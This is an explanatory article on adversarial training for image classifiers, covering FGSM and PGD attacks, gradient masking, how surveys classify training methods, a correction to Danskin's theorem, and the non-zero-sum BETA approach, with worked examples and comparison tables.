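# Limits of adversarial training that come from how its attacks are generated

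## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier learns from unaltered examples, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "cat". In adversarial training, a search procedure first makes a slight change to the photograph, chosen to raise the current model's error as much as possible. The model then learns from the altered photograph, which is still labeled "cat". Each time the photograph is used again, the procedure runs a new search because the model has changed.

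Adversarial training is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered within stated limits so that a model gets them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how a large image classifier labelled a photograph by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They also altered images of handwritten digits, more visibly. A network of a type that got about 1% of the clean digits wrong got 89.4% of the altered ones wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

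Training on such altered digits reduced that 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still failed on 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom give the model difficult examples to learn from. The benefit came from the procedure that chose the changes, here called the training attack. The model therefore learns only from the failures that the training attack finds, and training does not correct the ones it misses.

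### The perturbation set and the min-max objective

An attacker with no limits could replace the cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. So researchers fix in advance a perturbation set, the set of changes the attacker may make. The usual choice for images lets each pixel value move up or down by at most a budget ε, independently of the other pixels. The permitted images then fill a box around the original (a ball in the ℓ∞ norm). A common budget is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Another choice, the ℓ2 norm, limits the overall length of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any budget has to be small enough that the true label holds everywhere in the set.

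Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses. Write x for an input, y for its label, θ for the model's weights, δ for a change from the perturbation set S, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training should then solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

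The inner maximisation in the formula finds, for each input, the permitted change that raises the loss most, which is the problem of attacking the model. The E averages these largest losses over the data. Training then chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible.

If training could drive this quantity to nearly zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model, however an attacker searched for one. But the inner maximum is generally intractable to compute for a deep network. Training has to use an attack to approximate it, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that the attack comes close to the maximum.

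### Two attacks and one training step

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of numbers that tells for each pixel whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

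Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves the image outside the perturbation set, projection returns it to the nearest point in the set. For a box, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2. In each training step on an image, the attack starts from a random point inside the box. With the weights held fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result. It does this seven times, which is enough to carry a pixel most of the way from one face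 of the box to the other. The network then classifies the resulting image, and an ordinary gradient update changes the weights to reduce the loss on the original label. Each image requires eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM and one for ordinary training, so it is always tempting to use an attack that needs less computation.

Danskin's theorem is the theoretical justification for updating the weights at the attacked image. For smooth functions, it guarantees that the gradient at the worst point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because the network is not smooth and the attack only approximates the worst point. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments.

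To see how well such a model holds up, researchers run an evaluation attack on test images and report robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly. The number means little without the name of the attack. It also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, and includes among them adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence in use. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's insides and may only be able to send it queries. Mądry and colleagues simulated black-box attackers by building adversarial examples on a substitute network and carrying them over to the real one. Their CIFAR-10 results show how far the figure moves for one and the same network:

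| Attack (budget 8) | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a second adversarially trained copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an ordinarily trained copy | Black-box | 86.0% |

Someone who had tried only the attack in the last row would have concluded that the network was almost immune.

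### A case where one step is exact

For a linear model, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly without a search. Take a classifier with three inputs and weights (2, −1, 0.5), which answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) the score is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7, and suppose that "yes" is correct. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε should lower the first and third by ε and raise the second by ε. The score then falls by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε. No permitted change can lower it further, because each input has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that reduces the score.

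With ε = 0.1, the worst input is (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Its score is 0.35, so the label doesn't change. With ε = 0.25, the worst input is (0.05, 0.35, 0.15). Its score is −0.175, so the label changes to "no". The worst-case score reaches zero at ε = 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. This agrees with the general formula for linear classifiers that Zhao (2026) gives in *From Approximation to Emergence*, which divides the size of the score by the sum of the absolute weights.

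FGSM finds this worst input in one step because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the gradient at the starting point gives the right direction to move each input, all the way to the edge of the box. The example also suggests why images are so vulnerable. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of inputs. With three inputs the total is small, but in an image, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

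In a deep network, the slope of the loss can change over the course of an FGSM step. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and when an input crosses a crease, a pixel change that was raising the loss may stop raising it or even lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found that inputs and their FGSM examples lie on different linear pieces, with more creases in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The single step is therefore only an approximation. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small perturbation budgets, the loss is often linear enough that FGSM and PGD end up in nearly the same place. At larger budgets, the networks they trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

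### Why every attack overstates robustness

An attack returns one permitted input, and the loss at that input is a lower bound on the largest loss over all permitted inputs. A successful attack proves that the model can fail, but attacks can miss inputs that would make it fail, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

In the linear example, again with ε = 0.25, suppose an attack moves the first two coordinates in the right direction but the third in the wrong one. The score falls only to 0.075, so the evaluation counts the input as robust when it is not. Under the usual logistic loss, the attack finds a loss of about 0.66, while the true worst case is about 0.78. Only one of the box's eight corners flips the answer, so an attack that tried one corner at random would miss it seven times in eight.

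Loss measured under an attack underestimates the worst-case loss no matter how many test images one averages over, whereas ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate that converges to the true value as the sample grows. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and they showed that it can be very large. One defence, which had won a competition, cleaned up images before classifying them. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against adversarial examples built on the undefended network. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the cleaner and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. Running several different attacks and keeping the worst result narrows the gap, and standard attack suites such as AutoAttack are based on this idea. A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate,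 which is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters the model's answer.

The gap affects training as well as measurement, because adversarial training minimises the measured loss. That loss can fall because the model has become robust, or because it has become hard for this particular attack to search. The second outcome usually takes the form of gradient masking, where gradients no longer lead an attack to failures that still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as a mismatch between the local gradient and the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. A crude way to produce it is to make a classifier's output probabilities so extreme that the computed loss and its gradient both come out as zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even though the adversarial examples still exist.

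Designers have often built gradient masking into their defences, knowingly or not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. The paper also lists symptoms of masking: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some inputs.

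Mądry and colleagues' PGD training does fairly well by these standards. Athalye and colleagues believed that it did not cause the problem. Uesato and colleagues checked with an attack that estimates the slope from the network's outputs rather than using its gradients. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not this attack. They called this "far from conclusive", which seems right, because a second attack also gives only an upper bound on robustness.

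### Four ways for the training attack to fail

A weak attack search finds input changes that are much less harmful than the worst one permitted, so the model trains on mild or repetitive failures and the serious ones remain. For example, training with one-step attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks.

If an attack has the wrong objective, its search may work well but maximise a quantity that poorly predicts the model's mistakes. Uesato and colleagues, for example, replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes, because the margin is easier to optimise.

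Training with a narrow perturbation set leaves out whole kinds of change, no matter how well the attack searches within that set. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other distance metrics.

Invalid examples are altered inputs that no longer fit their original label. Training on one teaches the model a wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues describe an extreme case in which pixel values range from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each pixel by more than 0.5. The attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey.

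## How surveys classify training methods by their attacks

A training method's name rarely shows which part of the attack the method changes. Three surveys each classify the methods by a different rule. Some of these rules make it easier than others to connect a method with a failure such as a weak search or a narrow perturbation set.

### Sorting by the bound on the worst case

*Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) divides all defences into gradient masking, detection of adversarial examples, and robust optimisation, which means training for the worst permitted case. Robust optimisation methods differ mainly in how they handle the inner maximisation, the problem of finding the highest loss within the perturbation set. Adversarial training runs an attack and so works with a lower bound on this worst loss. Certified training computes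 and minimises an upper bound, which serves as a certificate if it is low enough. Regularisation methods penalise the model when small changes to the input alter its answer.

But an upper bound can be much too high. Interval propagation, one of the techniques Silva and Najafirad list, works through the network layer by layer, tracking only the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Suppose two units always hold the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −1 to 1. A model trained on such a bound learns partly to resist attacks that cannot happen. Exact solvers avoid this problem but become too slow as networks grow.

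The scheme is of little use for comparing two training attacks, since a one-step attack and a hundred-step attack both give lower bounds.

### Sorting by design idea

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) covers only adversarial training and sorts its methods into seven groups. Four of these change the attack directly. Curriculum methods vary the attack's strength during training, ensemble methods also build adversarial examples on other models, adaptive-ε methods give each image its own perturbation budget, and efficient methods reduce the computation needed to search for adversarial examples. The other three groups are regularisation, training with unlabelled data, and other variants.

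The groups overlap more than their names suggest. TRADES, which Bai and colleagues place under regularisation, minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(δ ∈ S) L(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the model's answer and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. In the second, the attack looks for the permitted change that moves the model's answer furthest from its own answer on the clean image. The label y does not appear there, so the attack can run on images that nobody has labelled. Several of the methods in the unlabelled-data group rely on the same split, with labelled images for accuracy and unlabelled ones for stability. They therefore share much of their attack design with TRADES, despite sitting in a different group.

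The second term doesn't use the correct label, so if the model classifies a clean photograph of a cat as a dog, the term trains it to keep doing so under attack. A later method, MART, addresses this weakness by putting more weight on images that the model misclassifies.

Adaptive-ε methods vary the attack budget from image to image because some images lie closer than others to the boundary between two classes. Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) gives each image the largest budget within which every altered version still belongs to the same class. According to Bai and colleagues, this reduces the loss of clean accuracy but slightly lowers robustness.

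They also cite evidence that the fixed budget may not be the cause. In several standard datasets, images of different classes are usually more than twice the budget apart (the budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10). The boxes around these images then do not overlap, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. However, the distances between images do not establish that a person would give every altered image in a box the original label.

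A model trained against one kind of attack often fails against others, such as those with a different norm or a larger budget. Bai and colleagues call this a limitation of adversarial training itself and write that the key is to solve the inner problem properly. This explanation conflates a weak search for perturbations with a narrow set of allowed perturbations, and a better search fixes only the weak search.

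### Treating the attack as a list of settings

In *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) organise the field by data, network design and training configuration. They count adversarial examples as added data, along with extra photographs and random crops, and classify the examples by starting perturbation, attack type and attack intensity.

Its general algorithm is more useful for tracing failures. It defines the attack as a function whose inputs include a starting perturbation, a label, a loss, a model to attack, a step size, a budget and a maximum number of steps. This makes it clear that the attack may use a different model from the one being trained, and a different loss or label from those used to update the weights.

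The starting perturbation shows how much one setting can matter. PGD usually starts from random noise each time it meets an image. Some one-step methods instead store the perturbation from the previous epoch (one pass through the training data) and continue from there:

δₑ₊₁ = δₑ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δₑ, y; θ))

After ten epochs, the image has received ten steps, although each epoch computed only one. These steps are not equivalent to a ten-step PGD attack, because the weights changed between them. A variant called FGSM-MEP adds momentum, a sum of earlier gradient directions in which older ones count less.

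Zhao and colleagues survey some methods that weaken the training attacks and others that strengthen them. One method tries several perturbation budgets and keeps the smallest that fools the model. Another generates several adversarial examples per image and trains on the most damaging. N-FGSM, a one-step method, drops the clipping that keeps a perturbation within budget, and its designers report that the larger perturbations reduce catastrophic overfitting. The survey lists these methods under "small" and "large" perturbations without testing them against each other, so it does not show which approach is better, or at what stage of training.

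The attack-type category also mixes ways of generating training examples with outside threats. One such threat is the delusive attack, in which someone tampers with the training data to degrade the resulting model.

Text needs a different search from images because words, unlike pixels, have no continuous values that an attacker can adjust slightly. One approach is to edit characters or words. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes one such method, mixup regularised adversarial training, which takes its examples from existing attack tools and trains on pairs of clean and altered texts. This requires knowing the attacks beforehand, and the resulting robustness is mostly limited to those seen in training. Another approach is to alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Gradients can guide this search as they do for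 pixels, but the altered embeddings may not correspond to any text that someone could type.

### NIST's view from the attacker's side

NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as answering questions. It classifies attacks by type of machine learning, by stage of the system's life, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it does not classify training methods by how they search for attacks. The scheme is meant for people defending a system, who need to know what could happen to it.

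The draft builds on an earlier series, whose 2025 edition treats adversarial training as a mitigation for attacks on deployed models. NIST lists it there as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient, along with randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely answer under random noise, and formal verification. The drawbacks NIST gives for adversarial training are lower accuracy on clean data and the extra computation needed to generate examples. NIST also states that stronger training attacks produce more resilient models. This is a reasonable first approximation, but researchers developed curriculum methods because they found that the strongest available examples were not always the best ones to train on.

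### The methods by how they generate attacks

The table below arranges methods by the part of the attack they change. Numbers in the cost column are multiples of ordinary training time. They are calculated from the times Zhao and colleagues list for a CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card, such as 24 minutes for ordinary training and 199 minutes for PGD training. Entries in words are estimates based on each method's procedure.

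| Part of the attack | Example method | Cost | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | One step from a random start (FGSM-RS) | 1.7 | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Number of steps | Several steps (PGD training) | 8.3 | Robust overfitting |
| Number of steps | One step per pass, with repeated passes over the same batch (free adversarial training) | 5.8 | Collapse at larger budgets |
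| Starting point | Perturbation from earlier epochs, with momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 2.4 | Collapse at larger budgets |
| Loss maximised | Distance from the model's own clean answer (TRADES) | 10 | Wrong clean answers become stable |
| Intensity schedule | More steps as the model improves (curriculum adversarial training) | Less than PGD training | Early attacks too weak to expose serious failures |
| Intensity schedule | Search halted soon after it succeeds (friendly adversarial training) | Less than PGD training | No practice on the worst permitted changes |
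| Source model | Examples built on other models too (ensemble adversarial training) | The basic attack, plus training the other models | Other models share the same weaknesses |
| Perturbation set | A separate budget for each image (IAAT) | PGD training, plus setting the budgets | Slightly lower robustness |
| Perturbation set | Several norms at once | About one PGD search per norm | Changes outside all the chosen norms |
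| Search space: pixels | PGD training | 8.3 | Changes other than small pixel shifts |
| Search space: text | Edits from existing attack tools (mixup regularised adversarial training) | Depends on how many edits the tool tries | Unfamiliar kinds of edit |
| Search space: internal activations | Altered word embeddings | Similar to a pixel attack with as many steps | Altered points that match no real text |
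| Search space: a learned attacker's output | A second network that chooses the attack's settings | Training the second network | Failures that the second network never learns to find |

The amount of computation depends on the setup. Bai and colleagues put PGD training at 3 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training. The risks don't always occur, and some apply to several rows. PGD training on pixels appears twice because it involves choosing both the number of steps and the search space.

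### Why the published accuracies do not rank the methods

A column for robust accuracy would not give a fair comparison, because the results that Bai and colleagues tabulate for more than thirty methods come from different experiments. The datasets range from handwritten digits to ImageNet, the networks from 8 layers to 161, the evaluation attacks from a single FGSM step to 1,000 steps of PGD, and the perturbation budgets from 0.005 to 0.3.

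The two rows for CIFAR-10 don't show which training attack works better, because the methods were tested with different perturbation budgets. Under 20-step PGD, an ensemble method has 52.4% robust accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' PGD training has 45.8%. But the ensemble method was tested with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 used to test the other.

Some entries are hard to believe. One method has 50.4% on ImageNet at a budget of 0.3, while another has 27.9% at 16/255, a budget nearly five times smaller. The first row probably contains a copying error. The second method is adversarial logit pairing, which trains the model to give similar internal scores to an image and its altered version. Bai and colleagues report in their own text that its original formulation did not work.

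The same table lists TRADES at 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a Carlini and Wagner attack with a budget of 0.031. Zhao and colleagues report 46.2% for TRADES under an attack of the same name at nearly the same budget. The networks differ, but the 38-point gap more likely comes from different versions or settings of the attack.

Zhao and colleagues have a better table, which keeps to CIFAR-10, one type of network and one budget. Even there, the order depends on the evaluation attack:

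| Training method | Minutes | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 199 | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 241 | 53.2% | 49.5% |
| FGSM-MEP | 57 | 54.3% | 48.2% |
| FGSM-PCO, another one-step method | 60 | 55.7% | 48.0% |

FGSM-PCO ranks first under PGD but last under AutoAttack, so part of its lead came from resistance to PGD in particular. All four methods are within 1.5 points of each other under AutoAttack, and the table gives no measure of how much results vary between runs. At this budget, the one-step methods appear to offer good robustness for the compute they require. At 16/255, however, FGSM-MEP's accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 0% in the survey's comparison of budgets, while PGD training keeps 22%.

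The second comparison also contradicts the first on one method. FGSM-RS ends with 0% under every attack in the table with training times, but has 42.9% under AutoAttack in the comparison of budgets. The budget is practically the same in both, and according to the captions, so are the dataset, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. A reader who saw only one of the tables would either dismiss the method or consider it a faster substitute for PGD training.

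Even if training methods were evaluated with the same attacks, their results could differ for other reasons. Bai and colleagues cite work by Pang and others, which found that many proposed improvements help less than their designers claimed. The learning-rate schedule and when training stops can account for much of the gain.

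## What theory says about training on imperfect attacks

Researchers have also asked what they can prove about adversarial training, because published accuracies do not show which training attack works best. Most guarantees assume that the attack finds the worst permitted change, but real attacks often don't.

### Danskin's theorem and its correction

Danskin's theorem, the 1966 result behind updating the weights at the attacked image, describes how the worst-case loss responds to a small change in the weights. This response is difficult to determine because changing the weights may also change which image is worst.

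Fix one image x with label y. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and φ(θ) for its largest value over the perturbation set S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the loss has a gradient in the weights which varies continuously with both θ and δ. If the weights move in a direction h, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max_(δ* worst) h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

where the maximum runs over every change δ* that ties for worst. If only one change is worst, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that change. Training can then treat the attacked image like any other example, and a small enough step against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

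Mądry and colleagues claimed more than this. According to a corollary in their appendix, a step against the gradient at any one of the tied changes lowers the maximum, as long as that gradient is not zero. They prove that a step along the gradient raises the maximum, and conclude that the opposite step must lower it. That is true of a smooth function, but the maximum of several smooth functions can have a kink where steps in both directions raise it. Cevher (2023) gives a simple counterexample in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*. The largest value of xδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |x|. At x = 0 every δ ties for the maximum, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but |x| grows whichever way x moves.

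In that case x is already at the best possible point, so no step could have helped. But a step can also go wrong when a good one exists, as in a model with two weights, a and b, and an image with two harmful changes, P and Q. The loss is a + b under P and −2a + b under Q (adding a constant to both would keep them positive without affecting the argument). At a = b = 0, both losses are zero. The table shows three possible steps, each of which subtracts 0.1 times a gradient from the weights.

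| Step against | New weights (a, b) | Loss under P | Loss under Q | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's gradient, (1, 1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q's gradient, (−2, 1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Two thirds of P's plus one third of Q's, (0, 1) | (0, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on P alone or Q alone raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1, and only training on the mixture lowers both losses. A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this increase, because a step of any size t against P's gradient raises the worst-case loss by t.

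Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) published the correction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, along with a method based on it called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). In the example above, that is the combination in the last row.

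The uncorrected claim matters because near-ties are common. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of seminar slides, Cevher shows that attacks on one image from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on an image. They reasonably took the similar losses as a sign that PGD comes close to the worst case, but the same finding is also evidence of near-ties. Training tends to create more of them, since lowering the highest loss brings it level with the next highest.

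A training step can raise the worst-case loss even when P and Q are only nearly tied. If Q's loss in the example is lower by 0.05 everywhere, P is the only worst change at the starting point and the theorem applies. But a step of 0.1 against P's gradient still raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.05. Only steps shorter than 0.05 lower it.

However, the flaw seems to do limited damage. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable when networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values that most image classifiers use). PGD training still did better on ordinary networks, which have batch normalisation and ReLU units (these output zero for any negative input). They say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, who worked on the correction, tells students that the lack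 of a guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

### When the attack misses the worst change

Even the corrected theorem requires the exact worst-case change to the input and a loss that is differentiable in the weights, and PGD training of ReLU networks guarantees neither. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows non-differentiable losses but still requires at least one true maximum. If the attack returns a point that is not a maximum, the computed gradient can be zero, which stops training.

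This is easy to reproduce with a single weight w = 1, an input x that the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1, and the loss max(0, wx). The worst input is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and gradient descent would reduce w. The loss is flat at zero around x = −0.5, so an attack that starts there does not move. The gradient for w is also zero there, so training leaves w unchanged even though a harmful input exists.

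Mądry and colleagues addressed both problems, arguing first that training will practically never land exactly on a kink in the network. For an attack stuck at a local maximum, they proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set S′ in which that point is the worst. Training then makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. This is a sensible explanation of why training on imperfect examples helps at all, but it still relies on the corollary where there are ties, and it gives no guarantee for the rest of S.

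### Maximising the wrong quantity

Even a perfect search could miss failures if it maximises the wrong quantity. The quantity that matters is the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot maximise it directly, because it jumps between these two values and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

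Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that cross-entropy is a good substitute for classification error when training the model, but not when generating attacks. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so training that reduces it also lowers the bound. An attack that increases cross-entropy raises the bound but may leave the error unchanged.

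Suppose a ten-class classifier can be attacked with only two altered images, A and B. On A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.28 and each wrong class 0.08. On B, it gives the correct class 0.45 but one wrong class 0.50. The loss is 1.27 on A and 0.80 on B, so a search for the highest loss returns A, even though the model classifies A correctly and misclassifies B.

Cross-entropy loss alone shows whether a model classifies an example correctly only when the loss is low or high enough. With 10 classes, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. A loss above ln 10 (2.30) means it has less than a tenth, so the prediction is wrong. Between these limits, the prediction could be either. With 1,000 classes, the upper limit rises to 6.91, which makes the uncertain range much wider. With two classes, both limits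 are 0.69, so there is no uncertain range.

Robey and colleagues also give a case in which an exact solution to the usual inner problem, maximizing cross-entropy, misses a misclassification within the attacker's reach. The classifier is linear, like the two-class example that one gradient step solved exactly, but it has three classes, with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1), the correct first class scores 1 and the other two score 0. The attacker may move the input by a total distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy, 0.97, is at (0, −0.2), where the first class still leads by 0.2. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss, 0.92, but the third class wins there by 0.57 to 0.43.

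Their alternative gives the two sides different objectives, which is what makes the game non-zero-sum. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, and the model still minimises cross-entropy:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ], where δ* maximises max_(j ≠ y) [ f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ] over S

Here f_j is the score of class j before the model turns scores into probabilities. In the ten-class example, the margin is −1.25 under A and 0.11 under B, so this attacker chooses B. In general, if the largest margin is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists. The BETA (best targeted attack) algorithm runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin.

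Uesato and colleagues had earlier switched their evaluation attacks to a margin because it was easier to optimise. The new argument is stronger because it applies even when optimisation is perfect. In practice, the attack still needs a good search. The margin of a deep network has many local maxima, just as its cross-entropy does, so when an attack that can get stuck finds only a negative margin, this doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

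If the true maximum of the cross-entropy over S is below 0.69, the model classifies every permitted image correctly, so Robey and colleagues overstate when they write that the usual approach "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Their objection applies when training cannot push the loss that low, as is normal on CIFAR-10, where standard methods still fail on about half the test images.

### What the non-zero-sum method achieved

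Robey and colleagues trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. They tested each model at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and at the end of training. A large drop between the two is a sign of robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on test images late in training. The accuracies below are the lowest across the five evaluation attacks.

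| Training method | Attack steps per image | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 10 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 10 | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps per wrong class | 90 | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps per wrong class | 180 | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

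Taking the lowest figure matters here because one result looks wrong. The last PGD-trained model scored 42.6% under APGD but only 39.9% under plain PGD-10, even though APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, is normally the stronger attack. If we used APGD alone, PGD training would seem to lose 1.7 points late in training instead of 4.2.

BETA's main advantage is that it stays robust to the end of training. At the best checkpoints, BETA with ten steps per class gains less than a point over PGD training, and MART is slightly more robust still but less accurate on clean images. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from the wrong attack objective. Their experiment can't establish this, because BETA also took nine times as many attack steps per image as PGD-10. Their comparison of speed and accuracy includes PGD with up to 20 steps, but matching BETA would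 take 90.

BETA has a clearer benefit when used for evaluation. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracies measured with 30 steps of BETA differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA ran about five times faster on average. APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets particular wrong classes, came equally close. This supports searching class by class, but doesn't show how much the change of objective helps during training.

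### Why training cannot use the exact maximum

An exact search would remove most of these difficulties, but it is computationally hard even for small ReLU networks. One way to show this is to build a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Each input starts at 0.5, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.5, to any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For a condition such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the network computes s = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃) and then 1 − max(0, 1 − s), which reaches 1 only if s is at least 1. To discourage values between 0 and 1, the network also subtracts a penalty of x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

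The network's output is the sum of the conditions minus these penalties. It equals the number of conditions only if every input is true or false and every condition holds. An attack that always found the highest output would therefore solve any satisfiability problem. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved the corresponding result for checking properties of ReLU networks.

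Even approximating the smallest change that fools a network can be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) shows that, when the change is measured by the sum of the changes to all inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the smallest one to within a factor of 0.99 ln n unless P = NP. Here n is the number of units in the network, so the factor is about nine for 10,000 units.

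These theorems are about worst-case networks, and a trained image classifier may be much easier to search. Exact solvers do finish on some small trained networks. The theorems therefore rule out a fast attack that is exact on every network, but they don't show how far PGD falls short on a particular one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times, and their results suggest that the shortfall is often small, although they acknowledge that a few isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist.

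### Learning from an attack oracle

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that doesn't know the perturbation set and learns about it only through attacks. In the most favourable setting, the learner can use a perfect attack oracle, which takes a model and a labelled example and either returns a permitted change that fools the model or correctly reports that there is none. They ask how many such attacks the learner needs.

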